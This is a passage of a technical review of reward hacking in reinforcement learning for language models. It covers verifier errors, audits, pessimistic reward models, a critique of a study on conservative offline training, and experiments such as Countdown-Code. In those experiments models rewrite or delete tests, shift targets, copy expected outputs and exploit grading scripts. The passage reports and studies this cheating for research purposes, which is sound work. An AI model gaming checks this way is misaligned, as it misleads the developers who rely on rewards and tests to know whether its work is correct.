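Suppose two of ten features explain why the rules blocked a request. An explanation that cites only those two features scores 1. One that cites all ten scores 0.33, because its recall is 1 but its precision is 0.2. The full reward also deducts points for long answers and wrong decisions.

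Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with either the exact reward or one of several faulty versions, and recorded the true reward in every run. The model started with a true score of 0.73 on rules not used in training. Where there were two runs, the table gives their average.

| What the training reward checked | Training reward at the end | True score at the end |
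|---|---|---|
| The exact reward | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Whether the cited features are enough to fix the decision | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Recall only | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Only whether the decision is right | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| The exact reward, misreading each feature 15% of the time | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| An outdated copy of the rules | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| A language model's reading of the explanation | 1.00 | 0.87 |

The second and third rewards do not penalise irrelevant features, and the model learned to cite more of them. In one run with the second reward, the average number of cited features rose from 5.1 to 8.6. Nearly every response earned full marks under the reward that checked only the decision, so 137 of the 150 steps produced no update.

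The outdated rules gave scores that were far too low but mostly kept explanations in the right order, and the model still improved. GRPO-style training compares responses within a group, so the ranking matters more than the level. Arunkumar and colleagues measure ranking errors before training with the *selection error* $s$, which is the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations. They then fit the loss of true score as

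$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\,s\,u,$$

where $u$ is the share of training steps in which the group's rewards differ. The fitted slope $\beta$ was 1.81 for verifiers that score explanations too high on average, and 0.77 for those that score them too low. If $s = 0.2$ and $u = 0.6$, the predicted losses are 0.22 and 0.09. The ratio of the slopes is about 2.3.

This ratio compares the damage per unit of ranking error from verifiers that overrate explanations with the damage from verifiers that underrate them. It does not compare equal numbers of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers. The total damage can still be similar. In the table, 15% noise lowered the true score to 0.66, and the reward that encouraged irrelevant features lowered it to 0.65. A developer would notice the difference in the training reward, which fell to 0.43 with the noisy verifier but reached 0.99 with the other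 reward.

The ratio rests on 13 training runs and is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 1.7 to 7.3. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software, they got 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5, so they claim to have replicated only the direction of the effect. The damage from training on the reward that ignored irrelevant features changed even more, from 0.22 in the original experiment to between 0.02 and 0.10 in ten later ones, for reasons they could not identify.

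Studies disagree about whether a verifier's random false acceptances do more harm than its random false rejections. Gupta and Joshi report a code-generation experiment in which false acceptances did more harm at equal $J$, while Arunkumar and colleagues cite a study on school maths problems that found the opposite. The evidence for preferring a strict verifier is therefore stronger for errors a policy can learn to trigger than for random ones.

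Most evidence on how these errors affect training comes from small, open models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and few models exceed 32 billion parameters. Results from Qwen models can also be misleading. In one study, training a Qwen maths model on random rewards raised its score on a common benchmark by 21 points, nearly as much as the 29 points from correct rewards. One explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark's problems. A rising benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that the verifier was accurate.

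Evidence from frontier models comes mainly from tests of finished systems, such as Helff and colleagues' counts for the GPT-5 family. Another study in the survey found that 13 frontier models exploited scripts for grading tool use at rates from 0% to 22.3%. Such results show that capable models find and use grading errors, but not how their training produced the behaviour.

### What the training record cannot reveal

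In the experiment with exact rewards, the researchers could see the true score fall as the training reward rose. A developer with only a verifier cannot measure the true score, and Moya and colleagues prove that even a complete training record, including every prompt, response, reward, probability and gradient, cannot replace that measurement.

The proof compares a world where every answer the verifier accepts is correct with one where some accepted answers are wrong. Training depends only on the verifier's reward, not on whether answers are correct, so the training record has the same probability distribution in both worlds. An alarm based on that record therefore goes off equally often in both, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

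The same reasoning applies to attempts to correct the policy. Suppose the verifier accepts answers A and B, but only one is correct. Making A less likely reduces errors if A is wrong but suppresses the correct answer if A is right. If the record is the same in both cases, no rule based on it can guarantee fewer errors without risking correct answers. Moya and colleagues point out that the same limit applies to penalties for changing the policy too much, since those penalties use only the policy and the verifier.

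The theorem covers every definition of correctness that is consistent with the verifier, including absurd ones. A person who reads a list of train names knows it isn't a general rule, and the renaming test uses the same knowledge. Monitoring can work in practice because it adds information about the task that the verifier's rewards do not contain.

Moya and colleagues add this information through *audits*, which reveal whether an accepted answer is actually correct. Let $g$ be the gradient of the verifier's reward and $p_A$ the probability of the wrong answers that audits have found. Their method adds a correction to each update,

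$$u = -\lambda\left(\nabla p_A - \frac{g^\top\nabla p_A}{\|g\|^2}\,g\right),$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength. The first part makes the audited errors less likely. The second removes any component that would change how fast the acceptance rate grows. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, whatever the correction takes from accepted errors then goes to correct answers.

One test of the method used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The task was to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint that was correct only in those two digits, so copying it earned a reward. The model was first trained on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers, then put through 20 rounds of GRPO. On test prompts, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the final model's answers, but only 2.2%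 were correct. Auditing all accepted answers raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing one in four raised it to 95.2%.

The partial audits probably worked so well because the errors came from a single habit, copying the hint. Making one copied hint less likely also makes the others less likely. Correcting some of Zhang's 55 different wrong programs would do much less to discourage the rest. The formal guarantee requires audits that cover every accepted error the policy might produce and a correction strong enough to outweigh the reward for those errors.

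### Pessimism about learned rewards

A checking program that accepts a wrong answer gives it the same reward every time, so repeated scoring gives no sign of uncertainty. A learned reward model, however, estimates scores from a limited set of human comparisons, so pessimism can lower the scores where those comparisons provide little information.

Researchers had documented reward exploitation with learned rewards before verifier-based training became common. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised against one learned reward model and scored the results with another that stood in for the true reward. With *best-of-$N$ selection*, which samples $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest estimated reward, quality typically improves at first as $N$ grows, then falls.

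Suppose one response in 200 is a wrong answer that the reward model rates above all other responses. If the highest-rated of four samples is selected, it will be such an answer about 2% of the time. With 512 samples, this rises to about 92%. The policy is the same in both cases, but a larger set of samples is more likely to include a response that the reward model misjudges.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, respond by penalising unfamiliar responses. They train a small network $P$ to predict the internal features $T$ that the reward model computes for typical responses. The prediction tends to be poor for unusual ones, so the squared error serves as a measure of uncertainty:

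$$\hat r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\|P(x,y)-T(x,y)\|^2.$$

The penalty was tested with Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at $N=512$. The predictor was trained only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Selection rule | GSM8K | Harder maths problems | BigBench-Hard reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
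| Reward model alone | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, selection by the reward model alone peaked at 79.3%, then declined as the number of samples grew. The penalty prevented this decline and exceeded the peak. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar response worked best. A pessimistic correction can reduce the influence of a poor reward model without making that model informative.

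Yu and colleagues give an example in which the response the reward model scored highest, out of 1,000, was long, wrong and not in the required format. With the penalty it fell to 996th place. A wrong answer in the usual format could avoid most of the penalty. Suppose it has an estimated reward of 0.9 and a prediction error of 0.1, while a correct but unusual solution has 0.8 and 0.5. If the penalty is $\lambda$ times the prediction error, with $\lambda = 0.8$, the wrong answer scores 0.82 and the correct one 0.40. The predictor is trained on the policy's own responses without correctness labels, so the policy's most common mistakes are likely to have low prediction error.

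Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, apply pessimism to the reward model itself. Their method, PET, looks for a reward model $r$ that explains the recorded preferences well but gives a low score to the policy that exploits it best:

$$\min_{r}\;\max_{\pi}\;\big[V_r(\pi)-V_r(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal D}(r).$$

Here $V_r(\pi)$ is the policy's average score under $r$, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal D}(r)$ measures how badly $r$ predicts the recorded preferences, and $\beta$ sets the weight on that error. The policy $\pi$ is limited to those that best-of-$n$ selection can produce. For any given $r$, the best of these uses $r$ itself to select, so PET repeatedly selects responses with the current reward model and then lowers their scores as far as the preference data allow.

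The experiments used 1-billion-parameter models that summarise online posts, so they did not test reasoning. A larger language model judged whether each summary was better than one written by a person. With best-of-64 selection, PET raised the share judged better from 32.0% to 39.2%. The next table gives this share after reinforcement learning with PPO, a standard online algorithm.

| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
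|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| PET | 36.0% | 40.8% |

PET prevented the collapse that Xu and colleagues saw when they removed the KL penalty. But its best result was only 0.6 points higher than the ordinary reward model's result with the penalty, so the two safeguards worked about equally well on this task. On a second task, writing positive film reviews, PET scored 98.3 and the best competing method scored 95.0. The PET policy for summaries had a KL divergence of 114 nats from its reference model. None of the earlier limits on changes in refusal rates applies at that distance, so a developer would have to test refusals directly.

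Xu and colleagues prove that PET performs comparably to any best-of-$n$ policy that the preference data cover, if the true reward is among the candidate models. The bound on the performance gap shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of comparisons, but it contains the factor $(1+e^R)^2$ for rewards between $-R$ and $R$. That factor is about 14 for $R=1$ and about 22,000 for $R=5$, so the guarantee is weak when rewards have a wide range.

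Pessimism can also enter preference optimisation directly. RPO, a 2024 method that Xu and colleagues use for comparison, solves a similar problem with a KL penalty:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_r\;\big[V_r(\pi)-V_r(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]-\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal D}(r).$$

The penalty allows the policy to be trained in the style of DPO. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (2025) uses a method from the same family, which trains a policy against a reward model that gives it the lowest score the data permit. In Xu and colleagues' tests, RPO's summaries beat the human ones 34.0% of the time, compared with 38.8% for ordinary DPO, so adding pessimism did not help in those tests.

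These methods lower a reward only where the preferences leave it uncertain. Suppose people compared a confident wrong answer with a hesitant correct one 100 times and chose the wrong one 73 times. The best-fitting reward for the wrong answer is then higher by 1. Removing that difference would increase the prediction loss by about 11. With Xu and colleagues' setting of $\beta = 10$, this would add 110 to PET's objective, while lowering the policy's score by at most 1. PET therefore leaves the wrong answer's reward almost unchanged, and more comparisons from the same people would make that reward even harder to lower.

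The penalty for unfamiliar responses has a related weakness if training continues. A list of train names may be unusual among the responses of a model that has just begun training. If verifier rewards then make such lists common and a developer refits the predictor on the policy's latest responses, the penalty on the lists shrinks because they are now familiar. Keeping the original predictor would preserve the penalty but also penalise any new, correct ways of reasoning the policy had learned.

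## Whether a more conservative start makes later exploitation worse

In a 2026 workshop paper, Sahoo and colleagues report that the more conservatively they trained a language model offline, the more it exploited its reward during later online updates. They claim that a conservative start does harm, rather than merely losing its protective effect during those updates.

### The experiment

The experiment used three copies of Qwen3-14B, an open 14-billion-parameter model, each trained with DPO on recorded preferences with a different $\beta$, the coefficient that normally keeps a model near its reference. Each copy was then updated online on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The proxy reward was the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models, each fitted to a different random resample of the preference data. The true reward was accuracy on GSM8K.

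Their measure of exploitation at online step $t$ is the *Goodhart gap*, and their measure of total damage is the area under its positive part (AUGC):

$$\mathcal{G}(t;\beta) = \tilde r_{\mathrm{proxy}}(t) - \tilde r_{\mathrm{true}}(t), \qquad \mathrm{AUGC}(\beta) = \int_0^T \max\big(0,\,\mathcal{G}(t;\beta)\big)\,dt.$$

The tildes mean that each reward is normalised by a baseline.

| $\beta$ in offline training | Cumulative damage (AUGC) | Average disagreement between reward models | Start of exploitation |
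|---|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 | Latest |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 | Middle |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 | Earliest |

Sahoo and colleagues explain the pattern through the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are. A high $\beta$ lowers the entropy, so the policy's responses fall in a narrow region. The reward models disagree more in that region, and online training exploits their errors faster.

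### What the damage score counts

The gap was negative for most of training. By the formula, this means the normalised proxy reward was lower than the normalised true reward. For example, a proxy reward of 1.2 and a true reward of 1.5 give a gap of −0.3. Sahoo and colleagues instead interpret the negative gap as the proxy overestimating true performance.

In the run with the lowest $\beta$, the gap fell as low as −3 million. Accuracy cannot exceed 1, so a gap that large suggests that the normalisation divided by a baseline of zero or nearly zero. For example, if the program had replaced a zero baseline with $10^{-8}$ to avoid dividing by zero, an accuracy of 3% would give a normalised reward of 3 million.

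AUGC counts only positive gaps, so it discards these dips, which could bias the comparison. If the low-$\beta$ run had a faulty baseline, its gap would be strongly negative whenever the model answered any problem correctly, and those steps would add nothing to its damage. Its low score of 31.1 could then come from the normalisation.

Discarding negative gaps can also reverse a ranking even when the baseline is sound. Suppose one run has gaps of 2, −3 and 2 at three equally spaced steps, and another has a gap of 1 at each step. The first run has more damage by AUGC, 4 against 3, but its average gap is a third as large.

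The threshold for the start of exploitation has a similar weakness. Sahoo and colleagues set it at the 75th percentile of all positive gaps, so about a quarter of those gaps will exceed it even if no policy exploits anything.

### Whether the explanation fits the evidence

The explanation's first step relies on a proposition that entropy falls as $\beta$ rises. But the appendix derives a non-negative slope, so entropy rises with $\beta$, and then presents this result as confirming the proposition.

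The derivation also leaves out a term for the reference model. With that term included, the best policy's entropy changes at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = \frac{1}{\beta^2}\left[\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{\beta} + \mathrm{Cov}\big(r,\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\right],$$

where the variance and covariance are over the policy's own responses. The covariance is negative when the reference model tends to give low-reward responses, so either direction is possible. In the earlier example, the reference model gives a precise answer, worth 1, only 10% of the time and a vague one, worth 0, otherwise. The best policy's entropy is then 0.58, 0.54 and 0.41 nats at the three values of $\beta$. If the reference model gives the precise answer 90% of the time, the entropies are 0.03, 0.17 and 0.25.

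The three trained models had almost the same entropy, between 0.81 and 0.82. If those figures are in nats per token, they are equivalent to choosing among about 2.25 to 2.27 equally likely tokens. A 1% difference seems unlikely to explain a nearly fivefold difference in damage. During online training, the low-$\beta$ model lost about 0.004 of entropy and the high-$\beta$ model gained about 0.0025.

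Other work on KL penalties is also evidence against the first step, that raising $\beta$ makes a policy narrower. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) proves that a KL penalty preserves some of the base model's diversity. In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), responses became more varied when the KL coefficient rose from 0.05 to 0.075. Both results concern penalties during online training, so they are only indirect evidence about DPO. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) points out that a policy can concentrate on a few high-reward responses and still have a small KL divergence from its reference. A conservative policy can therefore be narrow, but this does not show that raising $\beta$ causes the narrowing.

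Sahoo and colleagues found that responses' average cosine distance from the reward models' training data fell from about 0.175 at the lowest $\beta$ to 0.163 at the highest. On this measure, the more conservative model did start closer to the data, as the conventional argument assumes. In their paper's conclusion, however, they state that low entropy pushes responses out of the reward models' training distribution, which is the reverse of what they measured.

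Disagreement between the reward models rose with $\beta$, but not in proportion to the damage. From the lowest to the middle $\beta$, disagreement rose by 0.23 and damage by 12. From the middle to the highest, disagreement rose by only 0.06 and damage by 103. Sahoo and colleagues list this disagreement among the online results, so the updates may have caused some of it.

### Three settings and a changing penalty

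The three damage scores rise with $\beta$, which gives a perfect rank correlation, and Sahoo and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0000. But three scores have only six possible orders. If $\beta$ had no effect, they would still rise with it one time in six, so a one-sided test cannot give a p-value below about 0.17. The standard approximate formula gives zero for any perfect correlation, however few points there are.

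Their recommended protocol for future studies includes at least three random seeds, but their table gives one score per setting and no standard errors. The difference between 31.1 and 43.0 could easily be due to chance. The third score is much higher, but without repeated runs nobody can tell how unusual it is.

They also fit the curve $a\beta^b + c$, which has three adjustable numbers for three points, so a perfect fit was guaranteed, as they concede. They use the curve to recommend a limit of $\beta^* = 1.082$, roughly the point where predicted damage reaches 1.5 times its value at the lowest $\beta$. Using a factor of 2 instead of 1.5 would move the limit to about 1.4. They describe $\beta^*$ as a balance between alignment and the risk of exploitation, but the rule contains no measure of alignment.

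The online stage also differed across the three models. The online KL penalty scaled with $\beta$, and each model's reference was its own frozen checkpoint. If a stronger penalty restrains exploitation, it should have helped the high-$\beta$ model, which would make that model's result more striking. But a stronger penalty can also limit real improvement, and a smaller gain in accuracy widens the gap.

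A more ordinary explanation is that the high-$\beta$ model had more proxy reward left to gain. DPO and the reward models were trained on the same preferences, so a low-$\beta$ model may already have gained much of that reward offline. Suppose the original model has a proxy score of 0.50 and every run eventually reaches 0.90. A low-$\beta$ model that starts online training at 0.80 gains 0.10, while a high-$\beta$ model that starts at 0.55 gains 0.35. If the gap measures changes since the checkpoint, the high-$\beta$ run looks far worse, even though both policies may exploit the reward equally by the end.

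### How caution could help or hurt

The claim could be true in some settings, even though this experiment doesn't establish it. A high $\beta$ limits everything the model learns from the preferences, including any tendency to choose correct answers over exploits.

In the simplest policy that Moya and colleagues analysed, wrong answers that the verifier accepts become more common relative to correct ones once they make up more than half of the accepted answers. Suppose the reference model gives correct answers 10% of the time and accepted wrong answers 20% of the time, and the preference data give correct answers a reward 1 higher than all others. In a second case, the reference model gives correct answers 20% of the time and accepted wrong answers 10% of the time, and the preference data favour the accepted wrong answers.

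| $\beta$ | Errors among accepted answers when preferences favour correct answers | Errors among accepted answers when preferences favour the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 7% | 93% |
| 1.000 | 42% | 58% |
| 2.379 | 57% | 43% |

The most conservative start is the only one that leads to exploitation in the first case and the only one that avoids it in the second. The size of $\beta$ determines how much the model learns offline, but whether that learning helps depends on what the data favour.

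The best argument for Sahoo and colleagues' claim is therefore that a high $\beta$ keeps the model from fully learning anything useful in the preferences that it won't learn from the online reward. This argument doesn't depend on their account of entropy. They also suggest a mismatch between the two stages, with offline training improving one measure of quality and online training another. A model could then stay close to its reference and still enter the online stage with habits that the reward models score poorly.

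The main argument against the claim is that reward models are usually less accurate on unfamiliar responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes exploitation to a shift in the responses being scored. The reward model learns from an early policy's responses, but online training keeps moving the policy away from them. Retraining the reward model every few updates, with weights that correct for the shift, improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. If distance from the data is the main cause, a policy that starts closer to the data should be able to change more before its rewards become unreliable. Sahoo and colleagues' distance measurements are consistent with the first part of this argument, and their damage scores are too uncertain to refute the rest.

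### Exploits in the offline data

Researchers have better evidence on what happens when the offline data contain exploits. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives models a puzzle whose true reward is easy to check exactly. The model must combine a few numbers to reach a target, using each number once. It returns one file with its solution and another with the test. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the solution solves the original puzzle. A model can therefore earn the proxy reward by rewriting the test or changing the target to a number it can already reach.

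Khalifa and colleagues trained eight instruction-following models directly by reinforcement learning on the proxy reward, and only two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned the other models on 15,599 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before applying the same reinforcement learning. They kept only solutions that passed the returned test, but o4-mini had sometimes cheated, so about 1.2% of the examples, fewer than 200, contained exploits.

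After fine-tuning, all the models still almost never cheated. During reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B began to cheat, and in the final evaluation both did so more than 96% of the time. Llama 3.1-8B's cheating rate stayed near zero with the same data.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers repeated the procedure after removing the exploits from the fine-tuning data. Cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any method they tried. This comparison supports a causal claim because only the offline data changed.

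Another experiment used sets of exactly 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were exploits. Cheating began earlier with 10% or 20% than with 5%. By the end, Qwen2.5-3B cheated about 19% of the time with the smallest share and between 45% and 52% of the time with the larger ones. Llama 3.2-3B reached about 80% with all three. That model had cheated less than 20% of the time after training on the larger dataset, which contained nearly as many exploits as the 10% set but in a much smaller proportion. The two experiments used different amounts of training data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

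The offline examples also influenced how the models cheated. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B removed the check from the test in almost every exploit. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the two models that had learned to cheat without fine-tuning, always cheated by shifting the target and left the test unchanged.

The cheating also spread beyond the puzzle to HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. A language-model judge flagged solutions that copied expected outputs from the visible tests. Among solutions that passed those tests, the flagged share rose from 3% for the original Qwen2.5-7B to 38% after both training stages. Human checks of the judge found moderate to substantial agreement, so these rates are less exact than those for the puzzle.

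Fine-tuning on recorded solutions is cautious by the usual standards because it keeps the model close to behaviour that a capable model produced and that passed a test. Here the recorded behaviour included the exploit, and the test was the same faulty proxy that later supplied the reward.

### Staying close to a flawed starting model

A penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model does not remove an exploit the model has already learned. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on demonstrations of the same puzzle, 10% of which showed cheating. They then ran reinforcement learning with KL penalty coefficients of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. The cheating rate ended above 96% in all three cases.

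As in the earlier example of a verifier's mistake, the penalty was far too small compared with the reward of 1. If the fine-tuned model cheats once in 100 attempts, a policy that always cheats receives a penalty of only 0.046, even with the largest coefficient.

Damani and colleagues reduced cheating to 1% with a different way of staying close to the demonstrations. They trained a second model, the *discriminator*, to distinguish the demonstrations from the policy's outputs, and multiplied the proxy reward by its estimated probability that an output was a demonstration. True accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. They suggest that once cheating became more common in the policy's outputs than in the demonstrations, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign that an output came from the policy, which lowered the reward for cheating. They do not claim the method will always work. If most demonstrations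 cheated, matching them would preserve the exploit.

A heavier KL penalty can stop exploitation but also prevent most of the change that training is supposed to produce. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes coding experiments in which a model trained without a penalty cheated 49.8% of the time under the prompt it had seen in training. Increasing the weight on KL divergence suppressed the cheating, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's. A low rate of exploitation therefore does not show that a cautious method works, because a model that learns nothing also has a low rate.

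### How common the exploit is at the start

A conservative start might make exploits rare without removing them. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) measured how long such rarity delays exploitation. The company's researchers asked a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write a story about an ancient forest, and secretly rewarded it for including a particular word. They repeated the experiment with different words.

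| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Training steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

"Tuesday" was in 47.7% of stories by step 100 and still rising. Making the exploit ten times rarer at the start delayed it in these runs but did not prevent it. However, inserting a word is a very simple exploit that any model can produce by chance, and a more complicated exploit could be so rare that it never appears during training.

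The legitimate task also affected how quickly the model learned the exploit. In a second set of experiments, the model had to follow several writing rules while the word "silver" earned a hidden reward. When it got credit only for satisfying every rule, which it almost never did, half its responses contained "silver" by step 38. When it could earn partial credit and improve gradually, this took 58 steps, or 77 with a slightly shorter list of rules. A task that was too easy also sped up the exploit, to around step 50, because the model could not earn any more reward by improving at the task.

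This is another possible mechanism for the effect Sahoo and colleagues claim. If a high $\beta$ prevents a model from learning enough offline to make progress on the real task, an exploit may be the easiest way to raise its reward. A low $\beta$ could cause the same problem by making the task too easy. Neither possibility implies that damage rises steadily with $\beta$.

How often a model exploits the reward at the start of training predicts how exploitation spreads only when other conditions stay the same. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems and defined the onset of exploitation as the first step at which at least half the responses exploit the reward. Some models with a higher initial rate reached onset later than models with a lower one. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of responses per problem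 all changed when onset occurred.

The onset also varied between runs with identical settings. For each of eight training set-ups, Deng and colleagues used five runs to predict the median onset of five others. The average error was 23.5%, and for one set-up it was 44.5%. One run at each of the three values of $\beta$ is too few to distinguish an effect of conservatism from variation of this size.

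They also built a simulator that learns from runs of a small model and predicts when exploitation begins in a larger one, with an average error of 11.3%. They used it to help choose four orderings of the problems, which delayed exploitation by 96.6% on average compared with four simpler orderings. All the orderings used the same problems and the same starting model, so a developer can change the risk considerably without changing how conservative the offline stage is.

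### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment would vary the conservatism of the offline stage while holding the online stage fixed. The choice of base model matters because earlier reinforcement learning could have taught the model exploits or hidden them. For this reason, *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses models from late 2024, before training on verified answers became standard. Qwen3-14B is a later model, so this concern may apply to it.

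The experiment could work as follows:

1. Take one base model and train it with DPO at six values of $\beta$, spread over two orders of magnitude. Repeat the offline training with ten random seeds for each value.
2. Before any online update, record each model's accuracy, entropy, proxy score, rate of exploitation and KL divergence from the base model.
3. Train every model online on the same prompts, in the same order, with the same reward and the same reference model. Use one KL coefficient for all of them, then repeat with a second coefficient.
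4. Measure the proxy and true rewards on the same scale, from 0 to 1, at regular steps and at the end. Compare them with the base model's scores as well as with each checkpoint's.

The main outcome should be the average proxy reward minus the average true reward, including negative values and without dividing by a baseline. True accuracy should be reported separately, since the gap can also be small when nothing improved. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a sounder way to identify when exploitation begins. It fixes 12 pairs of thresholds in advance, with one for the reward gap and one for the shortcut behaviour in each pair. For each pair, it finds the first step at which both measures reach their thresholds, then takes the most common step across the pairs.

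Countdown-Code could supply the exact true reward. Half of the runs could use its editable test as the proxy, and the other half could use a set of learned reward models. Both are needed because the disagreement that Sahoo and colleagues blame arises only with learned rewards. The offline preferences should also come in two versions, one that favours honest solutions and one that sometimes favours exploits. If the worked example above is right, damage should rise with $\beta$ under the first version and fall under the second.

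Testing the entropy explanation requires changing entropy separately from $\beta$. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) uses a suitable design, comparing an entropy bonus with a penalty for moving away from a reference model while keeping the optimiser and other settings the same. If low entropy causes the damage, an entropy bonus should remove most of the difference between high-$\beta$ and low-$\beta$ starts. Retraining the reward models on the policy's new responses should reduce the difference more if unfamiliar responses are the cause.

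Testing one proxy and one version of the preferences with six values of $\beta$, two online penalties and ten seeds requires 120 online runs. Deng and colleagues' runs with a 4-billion-parameter model took about 49 GPU-hours each, so 120 similar runs would take about 5,900 GPU-hours, compared with about 9,000 for their own dataset. All four combinations of proxy and preferences would take about 23,500 GPU-hours, or about 6,400 with their 0.6-billion-parameter model. Starting with the smaller model would be sensible, although a null result could just mean that it was too weak to find the exploit.
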